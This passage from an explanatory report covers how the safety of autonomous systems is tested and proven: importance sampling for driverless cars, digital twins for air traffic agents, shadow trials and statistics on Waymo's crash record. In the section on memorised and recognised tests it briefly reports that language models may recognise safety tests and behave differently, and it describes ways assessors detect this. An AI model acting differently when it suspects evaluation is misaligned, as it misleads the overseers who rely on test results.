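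The weights can correct only for events that the altered simulation produces. Suppose the same car also fails to recognise mattresses. There is a mattress on the road on one trip in 20,000, and the car hits it every time. The true crash probability is then 0.00002 + 0.00005 = 0.00007. If the tester made cut-ins more frequent but left mattresses out, the estimate is still 0.00002, with a standard error of 3%, although the true risk is three and a half times as high.

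Including mattresses does not help much if they are too rare. Suppose the altered simulation includes a mattress on one trip in a million. A mattress crash then has a weight of 0.00005 ÷ 0.000001 = 50. About 99% of tests with 10,000 trips would contain no mattress, so their estimates would again be near 0.00002. The remaining 1% would usually contain exactly one, and the estimate would be about 0.005, some 70 times too high. The average estimate over many tests would be correct, but almost every individual estimate would be wrong.

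Arief and colleagues prove that such a mistake can be hard to notice. In their example, a system fails when some quantity is either very high or very low, and the tester concentrates on high values. The estimate approaches the probability of failure at high values alone, and the measured error can look reasonable because the runs include no failures at low values.

To reduce this danger, Feng and colleagues mix the altered behaviour with natural behaviour. If the simulated driver behaves naturally half the time, each move is at least half as likely as it would naturally be at that moment, so its weight cannot exceed 2. However, a rare failure that the tester has not made more frequent still takes roughly as many runs to find as in ordinary simulation.

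Arief and colleagues instead calculate an upper limit on the risk. They train a neural network to draw a boundary around all the failures, even if it also encloses some safe cases. Their guarantee relies on the assumption that once conditions are bad enough to cause a failure, making them worse never makes the system safe again. This is plausible for the strength of a crosswind, but less so for driving software that fails only when another car is in one particular position.

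A sensible precaution is to search for failures by several methods first, then make each kind found more frequent in the altered simulation. But none of these methods can restore an event that is also missing from the realistic simulation, so a statistically unbiased estimate can still be wrong for real roads.

### The Driving Intelligence Test

The Driving Intelligence Test, the companion to the Mcity exam, applies importance sampling to whole drives. It runs in a simulated copy of the Mcity test track, which has a main road, six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts.

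Liu and colleagues first simulated ordinary traffic, in which drivers choose their moves with the same probabilities as drivers in recorded data. Such data contain few crashes, so the team added human error. At each moment, a simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while, which can lead to errors such as a dangerous cut-in or a failure to give way at a roundabout. The team then adjusted the error probabilities over several rounds until the simulated crashes resembled real ones in frequency and type.

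The next step makes this traffic adversarial. For each nearby vehicle, the program multiplies the probability of each possible move by the chance that the move would cause a crash, then adds up the results. In an invented example, a car in the next lane has a 1 in 1,000 chance of cutting in now, and a cut-in would cause a crash 30% of the time, which gives 0.0003. An oncoming car has a 1 in 100,000 chance of swerving across the road and would almost certainly cause a crash, which gives 0.00001. The program selects the car in the next lane and makes its dangerous move more likely, while the others drive normally. The program estimates the chance of a crash using a model of a human driver, because the tester cannot look inside the software being tested. If the software drives very differently from the model, the program will often choose the wrong moments and the test will need more runs.

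The team ran Autoware, which had failed the exam, for about 3,500 laps and estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The estimate first appeared in an earlier version of the study (Liu and colleagues, 2025), so it does not describe the newest Autoware.

The simulation counts every collision, including those with a speed difference below 5 mph, many of which human drivers would not report. In the insurance institute's study of driverless cars, minor incidents inflated the crash rate about four and a half times. Dividing Autoware's rate by the same factor would still leave it more than 200 times the human rate. But the team bypassed Autoware's perception, as in the exam, so the estimate omits any crashes that its cameras and other sensors would have caused.

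With a crash rate this high, ordinary simulation could have produced 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles, so the test did not need importance sampling to show that Autoware was dangerous. The method would matter much more for a commercial robotaxi.

The laps also revealed specific faults. In one roundabout, another car edged slightly into Autoware's path. Autoware planned a way around it and then got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in particular relative positions, so a fixed set of test cases could easily have missed it. The Autoware developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

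Autoware also crashed repeatedly because it did not slow down for drivers who were about to enter a roundabout without giving way. It had the right of way, but a careful driver would have made room. In a third case, it stopped in the middle of a left turn on a green light and blocked the traffic behind. It had predicted that a car on the crossing road would continue into the junction, because it did not take that car's red light into account. The Autoware manual already mentioned this limitation, so it would have been easier to find by reading the documentation.

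### What matching the human crash rate shows

In ordinary Mcity traffic, the simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records for 2016 to 2021. Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation that the simulation is realistic. The proportions of crash types, and of crashes at different kinds of junction, were also close to those in Ann Arbor.

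But the team had adjusted the drivers' errors to produce this result, so the match doesn't test whether the simulator can predict crashes. It does show that the simulator can reproduce the known crash statistics, and a simulator that couldn't would be a poor basis for an estimate. A stronger test would be to adjust the errors using one city's crashes and then predict another city's.

A simulation can also produce the right number of crashes through two errors that cancel out. Suppose simulated drivers cause twice as many dangerous situations as real drivers, but the simulated drivers around them are twice as good at avoiding a crash. The simulated human crash rate would be correct. But an autonomous car in that traffic would meet twice as many dangerous situations as on a real road, and its estimated crash rate could be double the true rate. Comparing near misses in the simulation with real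 data would help expose the problem, because the simulation would contain too many.

The match also concerns how people drive among other people, so it cannot show how they would behave around a robotaxi. For example, they might start cutting in front of it if they learned that it always gives way.

### Generative simulators

Newer simulators generate traffic during a test instead of replaying a fixed scene. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, the open-source simulator that runs the Driving Intelligence Test. The simulator controls the other road users and can exchange data with a second simulator that provides the physics and sensor signals.

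TeraSim creates dangerous situations using rules, each with a condition, a behaviour and a probability. For example, if a driver is within 20 metres of a vehicle that is at least 5 metres per second slower, the rule for rear-end collisions may apply. Other rules make a pedestrian step into the road or a cyclist swerve. TeraSim can also close a lane for roadworks, and the simulated drivers then slow down, change lanes or take another route. Although someone wrote each rule, the combinations can surprise the tester. Sun and colleagues report that adjusting the frequency of these events makes estimating crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

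World models generate the scene itself, usually as video. Wayve's GAIA-1, for example, produces driving videos from earlier video, written descriptions and the car's actions. Such models could test a car's perception as well as its decisions, which the Driving Intelligence Test has not yet done. But Sun and colleagues note that they often get the behaviour of road users or the physics of vehicles wrong, and that the errors increase as the simulation gets longer. World models are therefore better suited to short scenes than to whole drives.

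By October 2026, Liu and colleagues saw world models, including NVIDIA's Cosmos, as a promising way to make simulation more realistic, but they still considered simulating human behaviour accurately over long periods a significant challenge.

A generated scene can reveal a fault even if nobody knows how likely the scene is. If a world model generates a child running out from behind an ice-cream van and the car does not brake, the developer can investigate why. To estimate a crash rate from that result, the developer also needs the scene's probability on real roads and in the simulation, which a realistic-looking video does not provide.

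### How much is enough

Since nobody can test every situation, a claim that testing was sufficient needs an argument about coverage. Part of that argument is a comparison of the scenario catalogue with what happens on the road, as the Mcity team did with local crash types. The coverage figure depends heavily on which crashes are chosen for comparison. The team's earlier catalogue also had 14 scenarios, and Liu and colleagues then put its coverage at 71.5% of crashes in the operating domain. The comparison must also include ordinary situations, because research cited by Liu and colleagues found that over 90% of autonomous vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

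The Mcity exam assumes that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones. Its 95% confidence therefore describes how the cases are spread out, and would be the same for any car that passed them all. Testers could check the assumption by running extra cases at random between existing ones of the same kind and counting the failures.

Testers of autonomous ships face the same problem on open water. *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems* (Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that places other vessels around a simulated ship, scores how well the ship avoids them and creates new encounters similar to those it handled badly. Its authors work at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships. Testing begins with encounters that a ship would meet within months, moves on to those it might meet once in 100 years, and stops when the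 remaining risk seems acceptable. Fleet size matters because 100 ships would together meet a once-in-100-years encounter about once a year.

An automatic search also needs a definition of failure. The international rules for avoiding collisions at sea use terms such as "ample time" and "good seamanship", which are hard to turn into a score. A ship might keep the required distance but turn so late that the other crew has already begun an emergency manoeuvre. Vasanthan and colleagues therefore want experienced testers to examine individual cases as well as the totals.

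Statistics can give a rough idea of how many kinds of situation are still missing. Suppose engineers sort 10,000 recorded traffic conflicts into kinds, and 30 of the kinds occur only once. By a standard estimate, the next conflict has a 0.3% chance (30 ÷ 10,000) of being a new kind. A fleet that meets 1,000 conflicts a day would therefore meet about three new kinds a day at first. The estimate depends on how finely the engineers sort the conflicts, and it no longer holds if driving conditions change, for example if the fleet moves to a city with trams.

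With more computing power, a search will find new combinations of the things already in the simulator, as it did in the roundabout. But if the simulator contains only vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, the search will never test a mattress that has fallen off a car. Engineers still need incident reports and experienced drivers to learn what to add.

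## Checking whether test results carry over to operation

A system can do well in an exam and in a long search for failures, yet fail far more often in operation than in testing. At least six things can cause this gap, and each leaves a sign that an assessor can look for.

| Why the score misleads | Sign |
|---|---|
| Operation brings a different mix of cases | Each kind of case fails as often as in the test, but the total failure rate is different |
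| The test left out some duties | Incident reports describe problems that fit no test category |
| People respond to the system | Results fall when real users replace written cases |
| Many units fail at once | Failures cluster in the same hour or the same streets |
| Training included the test cases | The score falls on new cases of the same difficulty |
| The system recognises a test | Its behaviour changes when the test looks like ordinary use |

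### A different mix of cases

Suppose a system handles 99.9% of common cases correctly and 80% of rare ones. If 0.1% of the test cases are rare, its failure rate in the test is

0.999 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.2 ≈ 0.12%

If 5% of the cases in operation are rare, the failure rate becomes

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.2 ≈ 1.1%

This is nine times as high, although the system is the same. Rare cases cause about a sixth of the failures in the test but nine-tenths of those in operation, so a developer who sets priorities from the test would work mostly on the wrong faults.

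The mix of cases can change for ordinary reasons. A prescribing service tested on young adults may open in a town full of retired people, many of whom have weak kidneys. An assessor can recalculate the overall failure rate for the new town from the failure rates for each kind of case, but not from the overall test score alone.

The recalculation is accurate only if the success rate for rare cases is accurate. A test of 10,000 cases with this mix contains ten rare ones, so 80% success means eight out of ten. A system that fails half the rare cases would still get at least eight of the ten right about one time in 20. Its failure rate in the new town would be about 2.6%. Testers should therefore add rare cases and weight the results, as in importance sampling.

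### Duties outside the test

For *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) watched controllers at work in two British operations rooms and interviewed them. When a controller knows an experienced colleague's style well, the two rely more on unspoken agreements about handing over aircraft and on shortcuts that save time and fuel. With a newly qualified colleague, the same controller works more formally and makes every intention explicit. Controllers also keep track of how busy their colleagues are. They learn which unusual situations require them to check a tool's output, and in those situations they compare it with what their other tools show.

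The Bluebird exam fixed the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance, so it could not test how an agent works with neighbouring controllers. An agent that passed might still hand six aircraft to a neighbouring controller in that controller's busiest minute. This would not change its separation and fuel scores, so the problem would go unnoticed until the controller complained.

Benchmarks for AI agents that work on computers have similar gaps. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) classified tasks from 43 benchmarks using an American government database of occupations. The tasks were concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of American employment. Only 1.4% of the tasks concerned management and 0.3% legal work, although most of the work in both fields is digital. Few tasks involved dealing with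 other people, which most jobs require. The benchmarks together covered 85% of the skills in the classification, but a skill counted as covered even if only one task involved it.

A good benchmark score can be weak evidence of how well a model will do a particular job. Two models with the same score on a programming benchmark could differ widely in how well they draft contracts. A law firm choosing between them could test both on the same sample of its past work and have its lawyers grade the results against the standard they expect of a colleague.

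### People who respond to the system

A randomised study led by the University of Oxford, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), measured how much of a model's medical knowledge reaches the people who use it. The researchers gave 1,298 people written descriptions of medical problems, drawn from a set of ten, and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor. Some participants used one of three language models, and a control group used any source they liked.

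When given the cases directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. On both measures, the participants did no better than the control group.

The models had the same knowledge in both tests, but people left out important details or did not pick the right answer from several suggestions. Bean and colleagues also tried simulated patients, but these did not predict the failures that occurred with real people. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information, but only another test with people would show whether they are. If prescribing software relies on patients' answers, testing it on complete, tidy records leaves out the exchange with patients,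 which is where the failures in this study occurred.

People's behaviour can also change after release. Patients may learn which answers lead to the drug they want and tell their friends. The system's results would then get worse over several months without any change to the software.

### Failures at the same time

Suppose each of 1,000 robotaxis gets stuck once in 1,000 hours and takes an hour to free. If the cars get stuck independently, about one is stuck at any time, and a small crew can deal with it. If they all get stuck together once in 1,000 hours, the average for each car is the same, but the company has 1,000 cars blocking the streets at once. A power cut that puts out a city's traffic lights can cause many cars to get stuck together, as happened to Waymo in San Francisco in December 2025.

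A test of one car measures only its average failure rate, so engineers need the fleet's records to see whether many cars fail at once. If a fleet averages one stuck car an hour and the failures are independent, ten or more cars will get stuck in the same hour about once in nine million hours. An engineer who sees ten in an hour should look for a shared cause.

### Memorised and recognised tests

Developers can unintentionally inflate a system's score if test cases end up in the training data. Keeping the exam secret, as the Bluebird team did, prevents this. But a machine-learning system can also memorise the simulator's behaviour. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* warns that when a simulator always produces the same flight path from the same instruction, many learning methods learn those exact paths and may then perform poorly with real traffic. Bluebird's simulator therefore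 varies how fast aircraft climb and fly, using patterns from recorded flights.

An assessor can check for memorisation by comparing scores on old cases with scores on new ones that experts consider equally hard. For real traffic, Keane and colleagues suggest leaving some airspace sectors or time periods out of the training data and testing the agent on those.

Language models may also recognise that they are being tested, and some have stated this suspicion during safety tests. If a model behaves well in a test it has probably recognised, assessors have weaker evidence of how it will behave in operation, although a stated suspicion does not prove that the model behaved better because of it.

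To find out whether a system behaves differently when it detects a test, assessors can run the same case twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with the typing errors, odd timings and irrelevant details of a real record. If the behaviour differs, the more realistic version is the better guide to operation. Assessors can also compare test results with logs from actual use. The problem concerns prescribing software built on language models more than a set of fixed rules such as Hawk, which cannot detect a test.

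### Comparing the simulator with recorded reality

The first remedy is to measure the simulator's errors, because running more simulations does not help if the simulator is wrong. Bluebird's agents work in a digital twin, a simulated copy of London's en-route airspace that draws on records of more than 20 million flights. Engineers can start the twin from a recorded situation, give the simulated aircraft the instructions the real ones received, and measure how far from the real aircraft they end up.

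Carvell and colleagues got their best-known accuracy figures by taking the logs of 46 runs of the three exam exercises and repeating the human trainees' instructions in the twin. Instructors had suggested that errors of up to 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically were unlikely to change which aircraft came into conflict. In the three exercises, 100%, 97.9% and 92.1% of the aircraft stayed within these limits. The team checked the others by hand to make sure that they neither created nor removed a conflict.

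The limits are looser than they look, because two aircraft that are each 2.5 nautical miles out of place in opposite directions can change the distance between them by 5 nautical miles, the whole of the required separation. The average horizontal error was much smaller, at about a quarter of a nautical mile or less. But the trainees' logs came from the training college's own simulator, so the figures show that one simulator can reproduce another. This is good evidence that the agents took the same exam as the trainees, but it provides no evidence about real aircraft.

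*A Probabilistic Digital Twin* compares the twin with radar data from real aircraft, recorded over one week in July 2019. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the most common type in this airspace, the twin's predicted rate of descent was wrong by an average of 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for the standard industry model. An error of 566 feet per minute that lasted two minutes would still put an aircraft more than 1,100 feet from its predicted height, which exceeds the required vertical separation.

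No simulator can predict each flight exactly, because controllers and their computers have no data on how heavy an aircraft is or how quickly its pilot will respond. For testing an agent, simulating flights that vary as much as real ones matters more. The team therefore compared how long real and simulated 737-800s took to complete a descent. The share of aircraft that had finished by any given time differed between the two groups by at most about 16 percentage points. The simulated times would have to shift by 32 seconds on average to match the real ones.

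Keane and colleagues have set no pass mark for these statistics and do not yet claim that the twin is good enough for its intended use. The model's training data came from July to September 2019, so a comparison with recent traffic would be more convincing than one with a week from the same summer.

Keane and colleagues also divide the comparison into stages to find where errors arise. They check the recorded data against the real world, the twin's replay against the recorded data, and the twin's predictions against the replay. For example, the recording system sometimes stores the instruction "descend when ready" as "descend now". A simulated aircraft would then start down too early, and engineers might blame the flight model for a fault in the data. The team uses radar to find when the pilot began to descend and corrects the record.

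Other errors come from simplifications. The twin does not yet support holding patterns, in which aircraft circle while they wait, and it treats an instruction to fly faster than a given speed as one to fly at exactly that speed. An agent could therefore do well in the twin without having to handle holding patterns or true minimum-speed instructions.

### Paired tests in simulation and on site

Recorded data show only what happened under human control. To check whether the simulator accurately represents the new system, testers can compare its results with those from the same cases run at the work site or on a test track.

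Testers need to compare simulation and track results case by case, because the totals can match even when different cases fail. Suppose a robotaxi goes through the same 100 cases in simulation and on a track, and fails five each time. If only one case fails in both, the simulator predicted one of the five track failures, missed the other four and raised four false alarms.

Comparing stopping distances gives more information than comparing pass/fail results. If the car stops 2 metres from a dummy in simulation but 1.2 metres from it on the track, it passes both times, yet the simulator has overstated the margin by 0.8 metres. If it does so consistently, every simulated stop with less than 0.8 metres to spare could be a real collision. Testers should repeat each track case several times, because a damp surface or a colder tyre also changes the stopping distance, and they might otherwise mistake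 this variation for simulator error.

The work site can also contain faults that no simulator would include. For example, a clinic may record weight in pounds while its new prescribing software expects kilograms. The software would then read 150 pounds as 150 kilograms and more than double any dose proportional to weight. Testers can catch this before the clinic starts using the software by entering the same invented patients in the developer's test version and in the clinic's own system, then comparing the results.

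Paired tests cannot cover cases that are too dangerous to stage, such as a high-speed crash with real people in the road. Testers have to assume that a simulator's accuracy in staged cases carries over to these. The assumption is safer if the simulator's errors stay small as the staged cases get harder.

### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the system receives live data and makes decisions, but its decisions have no effect and a human keeps all the authority. This tests the system on the real mix of cases, including missing and late data, at almost no risk to the public.

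Running on live data can itself be a hard test. When Bluebird's twin reproduces a past day, it can use weather that meteorologists reconstructed afterwards, but in live use it has only the forecast. Keane and colleagues want the twin to monitor whether the incoming data are fresh and whether the traffic is still within the conditions the twin was built for. If either check fails, it should warn the agents that its predictions are no longer reliable.

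Project Bluebird's team planned a live shadow trial for 2026 and hoped it would be the world's first for a sector of airspace. In the design Karp and Iannotta describe, an agent would receive live information about the aircraft over Britain and send its instructions to digital copies of those aircraft. The team would compare its performance with that of the human controllers on duty. Data could flow only out of the operations room, so nothing the agent did could reach the controllers' systems.

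By early December 2026 the project appeared not to have published any results from the trial or announced that it had taken place. Keane and colleagues wrote that the team had recently gained access to live data and was still developing the means to use them. NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (March 2026) does not mention a trial. In November, *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) still described controllers watching the agents in simulation. The trial may have been delayed, or its results may be awaiting publication. For now, the public evidence about these agents comes from simulated and recorded traffic.

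The study by Procter, De Ath and colleagues shows issues a shadow trial would have to resolve. Controllers commented aloud while they watched Hawk and Falcon. Hawk treated one aircraft as a possible conflict because a faster one was behind it, but the controllers pointed out that the faster aircraft was gaining by only 12 knots. At that rate, it would need 25 minutes to gain 5 nautical miles. The controllers also could not understand why Hawk kept giving headings to another aircraft that could have returned to its own route.

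A computer comparing Hawk's decisions with a human's would record both as disagreements, and it would record an instruction that caused a collision the same way. Experts have to judge which disagreements are dangerous, which are only clumsy and which improve on the human's decision. At 10,000 decisions a day, a 2% disagreement rate would give them 200 to review. They should also review some agreements, because Hawk and the human may both be wrong.

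In shadow operation, the system's choices never change what happens next, and this is the method's main limit. Suppose driving software would let a car drift 5 centimetres further left each second than the human driver does. In shadow operation, every comparison starts from where the human has put the car, so the recorded difference is always 5 centimetres. If the software were in control and nothing corrected the drift, the car would be a metre out of place after 20 seconds. A careful driver also avoids the situations in which the software would have most trouble, and other road users never react to the software's decisions.

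Bluebird's design partly avoids this limit. Once an aircraft enters the agent's sector, the twin simulates its flight according to the agent's instructions until it leaves the airspace. The agent therefore has to deal with the results of its own decisions, although the simulator calculates them. Aircraft in other sectors still repeat their real movements, so if the agent delivers an aircraft too high, no neighbouring controller moves the others out of the way. People can also control the neighbouring sectors in the twin, which would bring back some of these reactions, but they would still be directing simulated aircraft.

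### Writing down predictions before release

Any test programme implies a prediction about how the system will perform in operation. The developer should write that prediction down before release and give the regulator a dated copy. Otherwise, almost any later result can be made to look like what the developer expected. The document should define what counts as a failure, state how often each kind of case will occur, and give the expected failure rate for each kind.

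Using the figures from the case-mix example, the developer would predict that 0.1% of cases will be rare and that 0.12% of all cases will fail, or about 12 of the first 10,000. If the prediction is right, the number of failures will be between 6 and 19 about 19 times in 20. If the actual number is 110, something in the prediction was wrong, and the developer can use the detailed figures to help find out what.

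The same total of 110 failures could have different causes. If 5% of the cases turn out to be rare, the test measured the system correctly but the developer misjudged the mix of cases. The company could restrict the service to fewer kinds of case or improve how the system handles the rare ones. If only 0.1% are rare and they fail no more often than before, the success rate on common cases must have dropped from 99.9% to about 98.9%. The company should look for a difference between the tested system and the one in use, such as a dirty sensor, a software update or a new data format.

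Serious accidents are too rare to test a prediction quickly, so the document should also cover common, harmless events. For a robotaxi, these include hard braking and requests for remote assistance. For prescribing software, they include prescriptions that a pharmacist questions. If the simulator predicted two requests for assistance per 100 rides and the cars make six, the simulator is wrong about something, and its estimate of the crash rate deserves less trust even though nobody has been hurt.

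A result much better than predicted also needs an explanation. Two failures instead of the predicted 12 could mean that the system is safer than the developer thought, or that staff are not reporting the failures they see.

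## Calculating how much operation proves

Once a system works without a human operator, it builds up a service record of how much it has operated and how many harmful events have occurred. Even a long record can prove little about the worst accidents, because a dangerous system may go years without one.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has run for *n* hours without a failure. If it fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and one failure does not make another more likely, the chance of such a clean record is e^(−λ*n*). Setting this chance to 5% gives

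e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a system runs for *n* hours without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/*n* per hour. If the true rate were higher, the system would have had less than a 5% chance of running that long without a failure.

The unit can also be miles or patients. In Utah, Nolla's acne system may issue prescriptions by itself after its first 100 patients. If none of those 100 is harmed, the upper bound on the harm rate is 3%. Lowering that bound to one patient in 10,000 takes 30,000 patients without harm.

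Failures raise the bound to about 4.7/*n* after one, 6.3/*n* after two and 7.8/*n* after three. A developer cannot avoid this by restarting the count after each failure. If a system's true failure rate equals the bound for zero failures, each new attempt has a 5% chance of finishing without a failure, so the system has about an even chance of at least one clean run in 14 attempts.

### From road deaths to a billion hours

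Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this calculation to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car is at least this safe, it must drive

3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years. The distance is less daunting now. In June 2026 Waymo (2026) reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, a pace at which 275 million miles take about 16 months. One death on the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

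A car as safe as a human would average three deaths in 275 million miles, so a car that has none is probably much safer. Proving a small improvement takes far longer. If a car's death rate is 20% below the human rate, Kalra and Paddock's method requires about 5 billion miles to show that it is lower at all. Humans would average 54 deaths over this distance and the car 43. Chance typically moves the car's count by about 6.6 (the square root of 43), so the gap of 11 is just large enough for 95% confidence. At 4 million miles a week, the test would last 24 years.

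Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, one per billion hours, takes 3 billion failure-free hours to prove. That is about 342,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously, or 342 years for 1,000 aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the limit is reasonable. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years of service. But the fleet would fly only about 100 million hours in those 30 years, a thirtieth of what the proof requires.

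Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach the same conclusion for a requirement ten times as strict, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A tester running one copy of the system would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years.

Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the test enough. Common faults show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. Littlewood and Strigini describe a military command system whose average time between failures rose about 3.6-fold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only more failure-free running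 can show that it did not.

Separate teams can also write several versions of the software, so that the others can outvote a version that fails. This makes failures extremely rare only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot confirm this independence, because they would have to run long enough to observe the versions failing together.

These limits matter less for systems that make few decisions. Flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second, and each is a chance to fail. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's million years of testing fall to 16 months. The limits also matter less where the human operator fails often. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of surgery, where a moderately reliable robot could reduce the present risk.

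### Combining operation with earlier evidence

The 3/*n* rule uses only the service record, but assessors usually know more. For example, engineers may have verified the car's emergency-stop system or found no serious failures in a long search by simulation. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge. It starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before the system enters service, then updates the prior with the service record. The result is the probability that the true rate is below some limit, which the 3/*n* rule does not provide.

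If the record contains few failures, the result depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone could justify an exact probability for every possible failure rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor makes only the few statements that the evidence supports, then uses whichever prior consistent with them leads to the least favourable conclusion. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues laid some of the groundwork in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), where they argued that safety claims are rarely certain and will continue to need expert judgement.

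*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to Kalra and Paddock's problem. Before any road testing, an assessor is 90% confident that a car is at least 100 times as safe as human drivers. In the worst case consistent with this belief, there is a 90% chance that the car is exactly 100 times as safe and a 10% chance that it is very slightly less safe than human drivers.

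The car then drives 69 million miles without a death. A car 100 times as safe as a human had a 99% chance of doing so, and a car at the human level had a 47% chance. The updated confidence is

(0.9 × 0.99) ÷ (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.47) ≈ 95%

The assessor reaches 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human after a quarter of the 275 million miles, but this reduction comes entirely from the assessor's prior confidence. An assessor who started with 10% confidence would need 476 million miles, and one who started with 95% would need none.

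A single death can reverse the advantage. Suppose the car has had one, and the company claims a rate of about four deaths per billion miles, less than half the human rate. Conservative inference with the same 90% belief then requires 3.9 billion miles, whereas a Bayesian analysis that starts by treating all rates as equally likely requires 1.15 billion. In the worst case, the 90% probability is now assigned to the car being almost perfect. Such a car would almost never kill anyone, so the death suggests that the company's car falls in the remaining 10%, where cars are less safe.

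Critics question where the prior comes from. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) concludes that using Bayesian statistics does not, by itself, justify less real-world driving. Zhao and colleagues would base the prior on how many similar systems, developed and checked in similar ways, later proved safe in long operation. The principle is sound, but there are very few earlier driverless cars to count, so 90% confidence would be hard to defend today. An assessor who uses the method should at least publish results for several priors, because a reader who sees both 69 and 476 million miles can tell how much the conclusion depends on the prior.

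Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that a cautious prior for one claim can be too optimistic for another. An assessor who has found the worst case for the claim "the failure rate is below this limit" must work it out again for the claim "the system will get through the next year without a failure".

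The data can also be too crude. For example, a log might show that the component that decides whether to stop the car made four wrong decisions in 50,000. If the log omits the type of each mistake, the assessor cannot tell needless stops from missed dangers. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that conclusions from such a log can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to be conservative.

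### Waymo's record through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. According to Waymo, they had 55 fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%.

The underlying counts follow from these figures. If humans would have had *E* crashes and Waymo had about 5.2% of that number (the unrounded reduction is 94.8%), then

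*E* − 0.052 × *E* = 55, so *E* ≈ 58

and Waymo had about three. The rates for each city imply two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix.

Three is a small count, and the same cars might have had one or six with different luck. The standard 95% interval for an observed count of three runs from 0.62 to 8.77. Dividing both ends by 58 gives 1% and 15%, so if the human rate is exact, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. The human rate is uncertain, but the 58 would have to be more than six times too high for the record to be compatible with no improvement.

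Less serious crashes are more common, so they allow a narrower estimate. Waymo had about 183 crashes with any reported injury, 82% fewer than the 1,024 expected of human drivers, with an interval of about 79% to 85%. The reduction varied greatly by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected, a reduction of only about half.

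The results for single cities need more care. Waymo had no crashes with a serious injury or death in Los Angeles or Atlanta, a 100% reduction in both. Human drivers would have had about ten in Los Angeles and only about 1.9 in Atlanta. When no crashes are observed, the upper bound on the expected number is three. Waymo's true rate is therefore probably at least 70% below the human rate in Los Angeles, but in Atlanta it could be almost 60% above it.

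### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and publishes no separate figure for deaths. It considers its mileage still too low for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. Combining the two makes sense, because a car that injured few people but killed many would look safe if only injuries were counted. But the 95% reduction therefore applies to the combined count, not to deaths alone.

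In the cities and years that Teoh and colleagues examined in the insurance institute's study, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Waymo had none in 50 million miles. At the human rate, it would have averaged roughly 1.1 and had a 33% chance of having none, so this result proves very little.

At the human rate, 271 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes. Waymo counted about three crashes with a serious injury or death, so at most three of the crashes it counted were fatal. If none were, the record would be good evidence of an improvement, because drivers at the human rate would have only a 1 in 400 chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance. If all three were, the evidence would be weak, because those drivers would have about a 15% chance of having three or fewer. Publishing the number of fatal crashes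 would largely settle which case applies.

Waymo also has indirect evidence from simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced the other driver. The company adds that its cars do not speed and are never driven drunk or distracted, which removes several leading causes of death. This evidence makes fewer deaths likely, but it cannot rule out a rare and deadly fault that human drivers do not have.

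### Building the human comparison

The comparison also needs a crash rate for human drivers, and each step in calculating that rate can change the result. Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and miles driven in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out motorways because its own motorway mileage is still small. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

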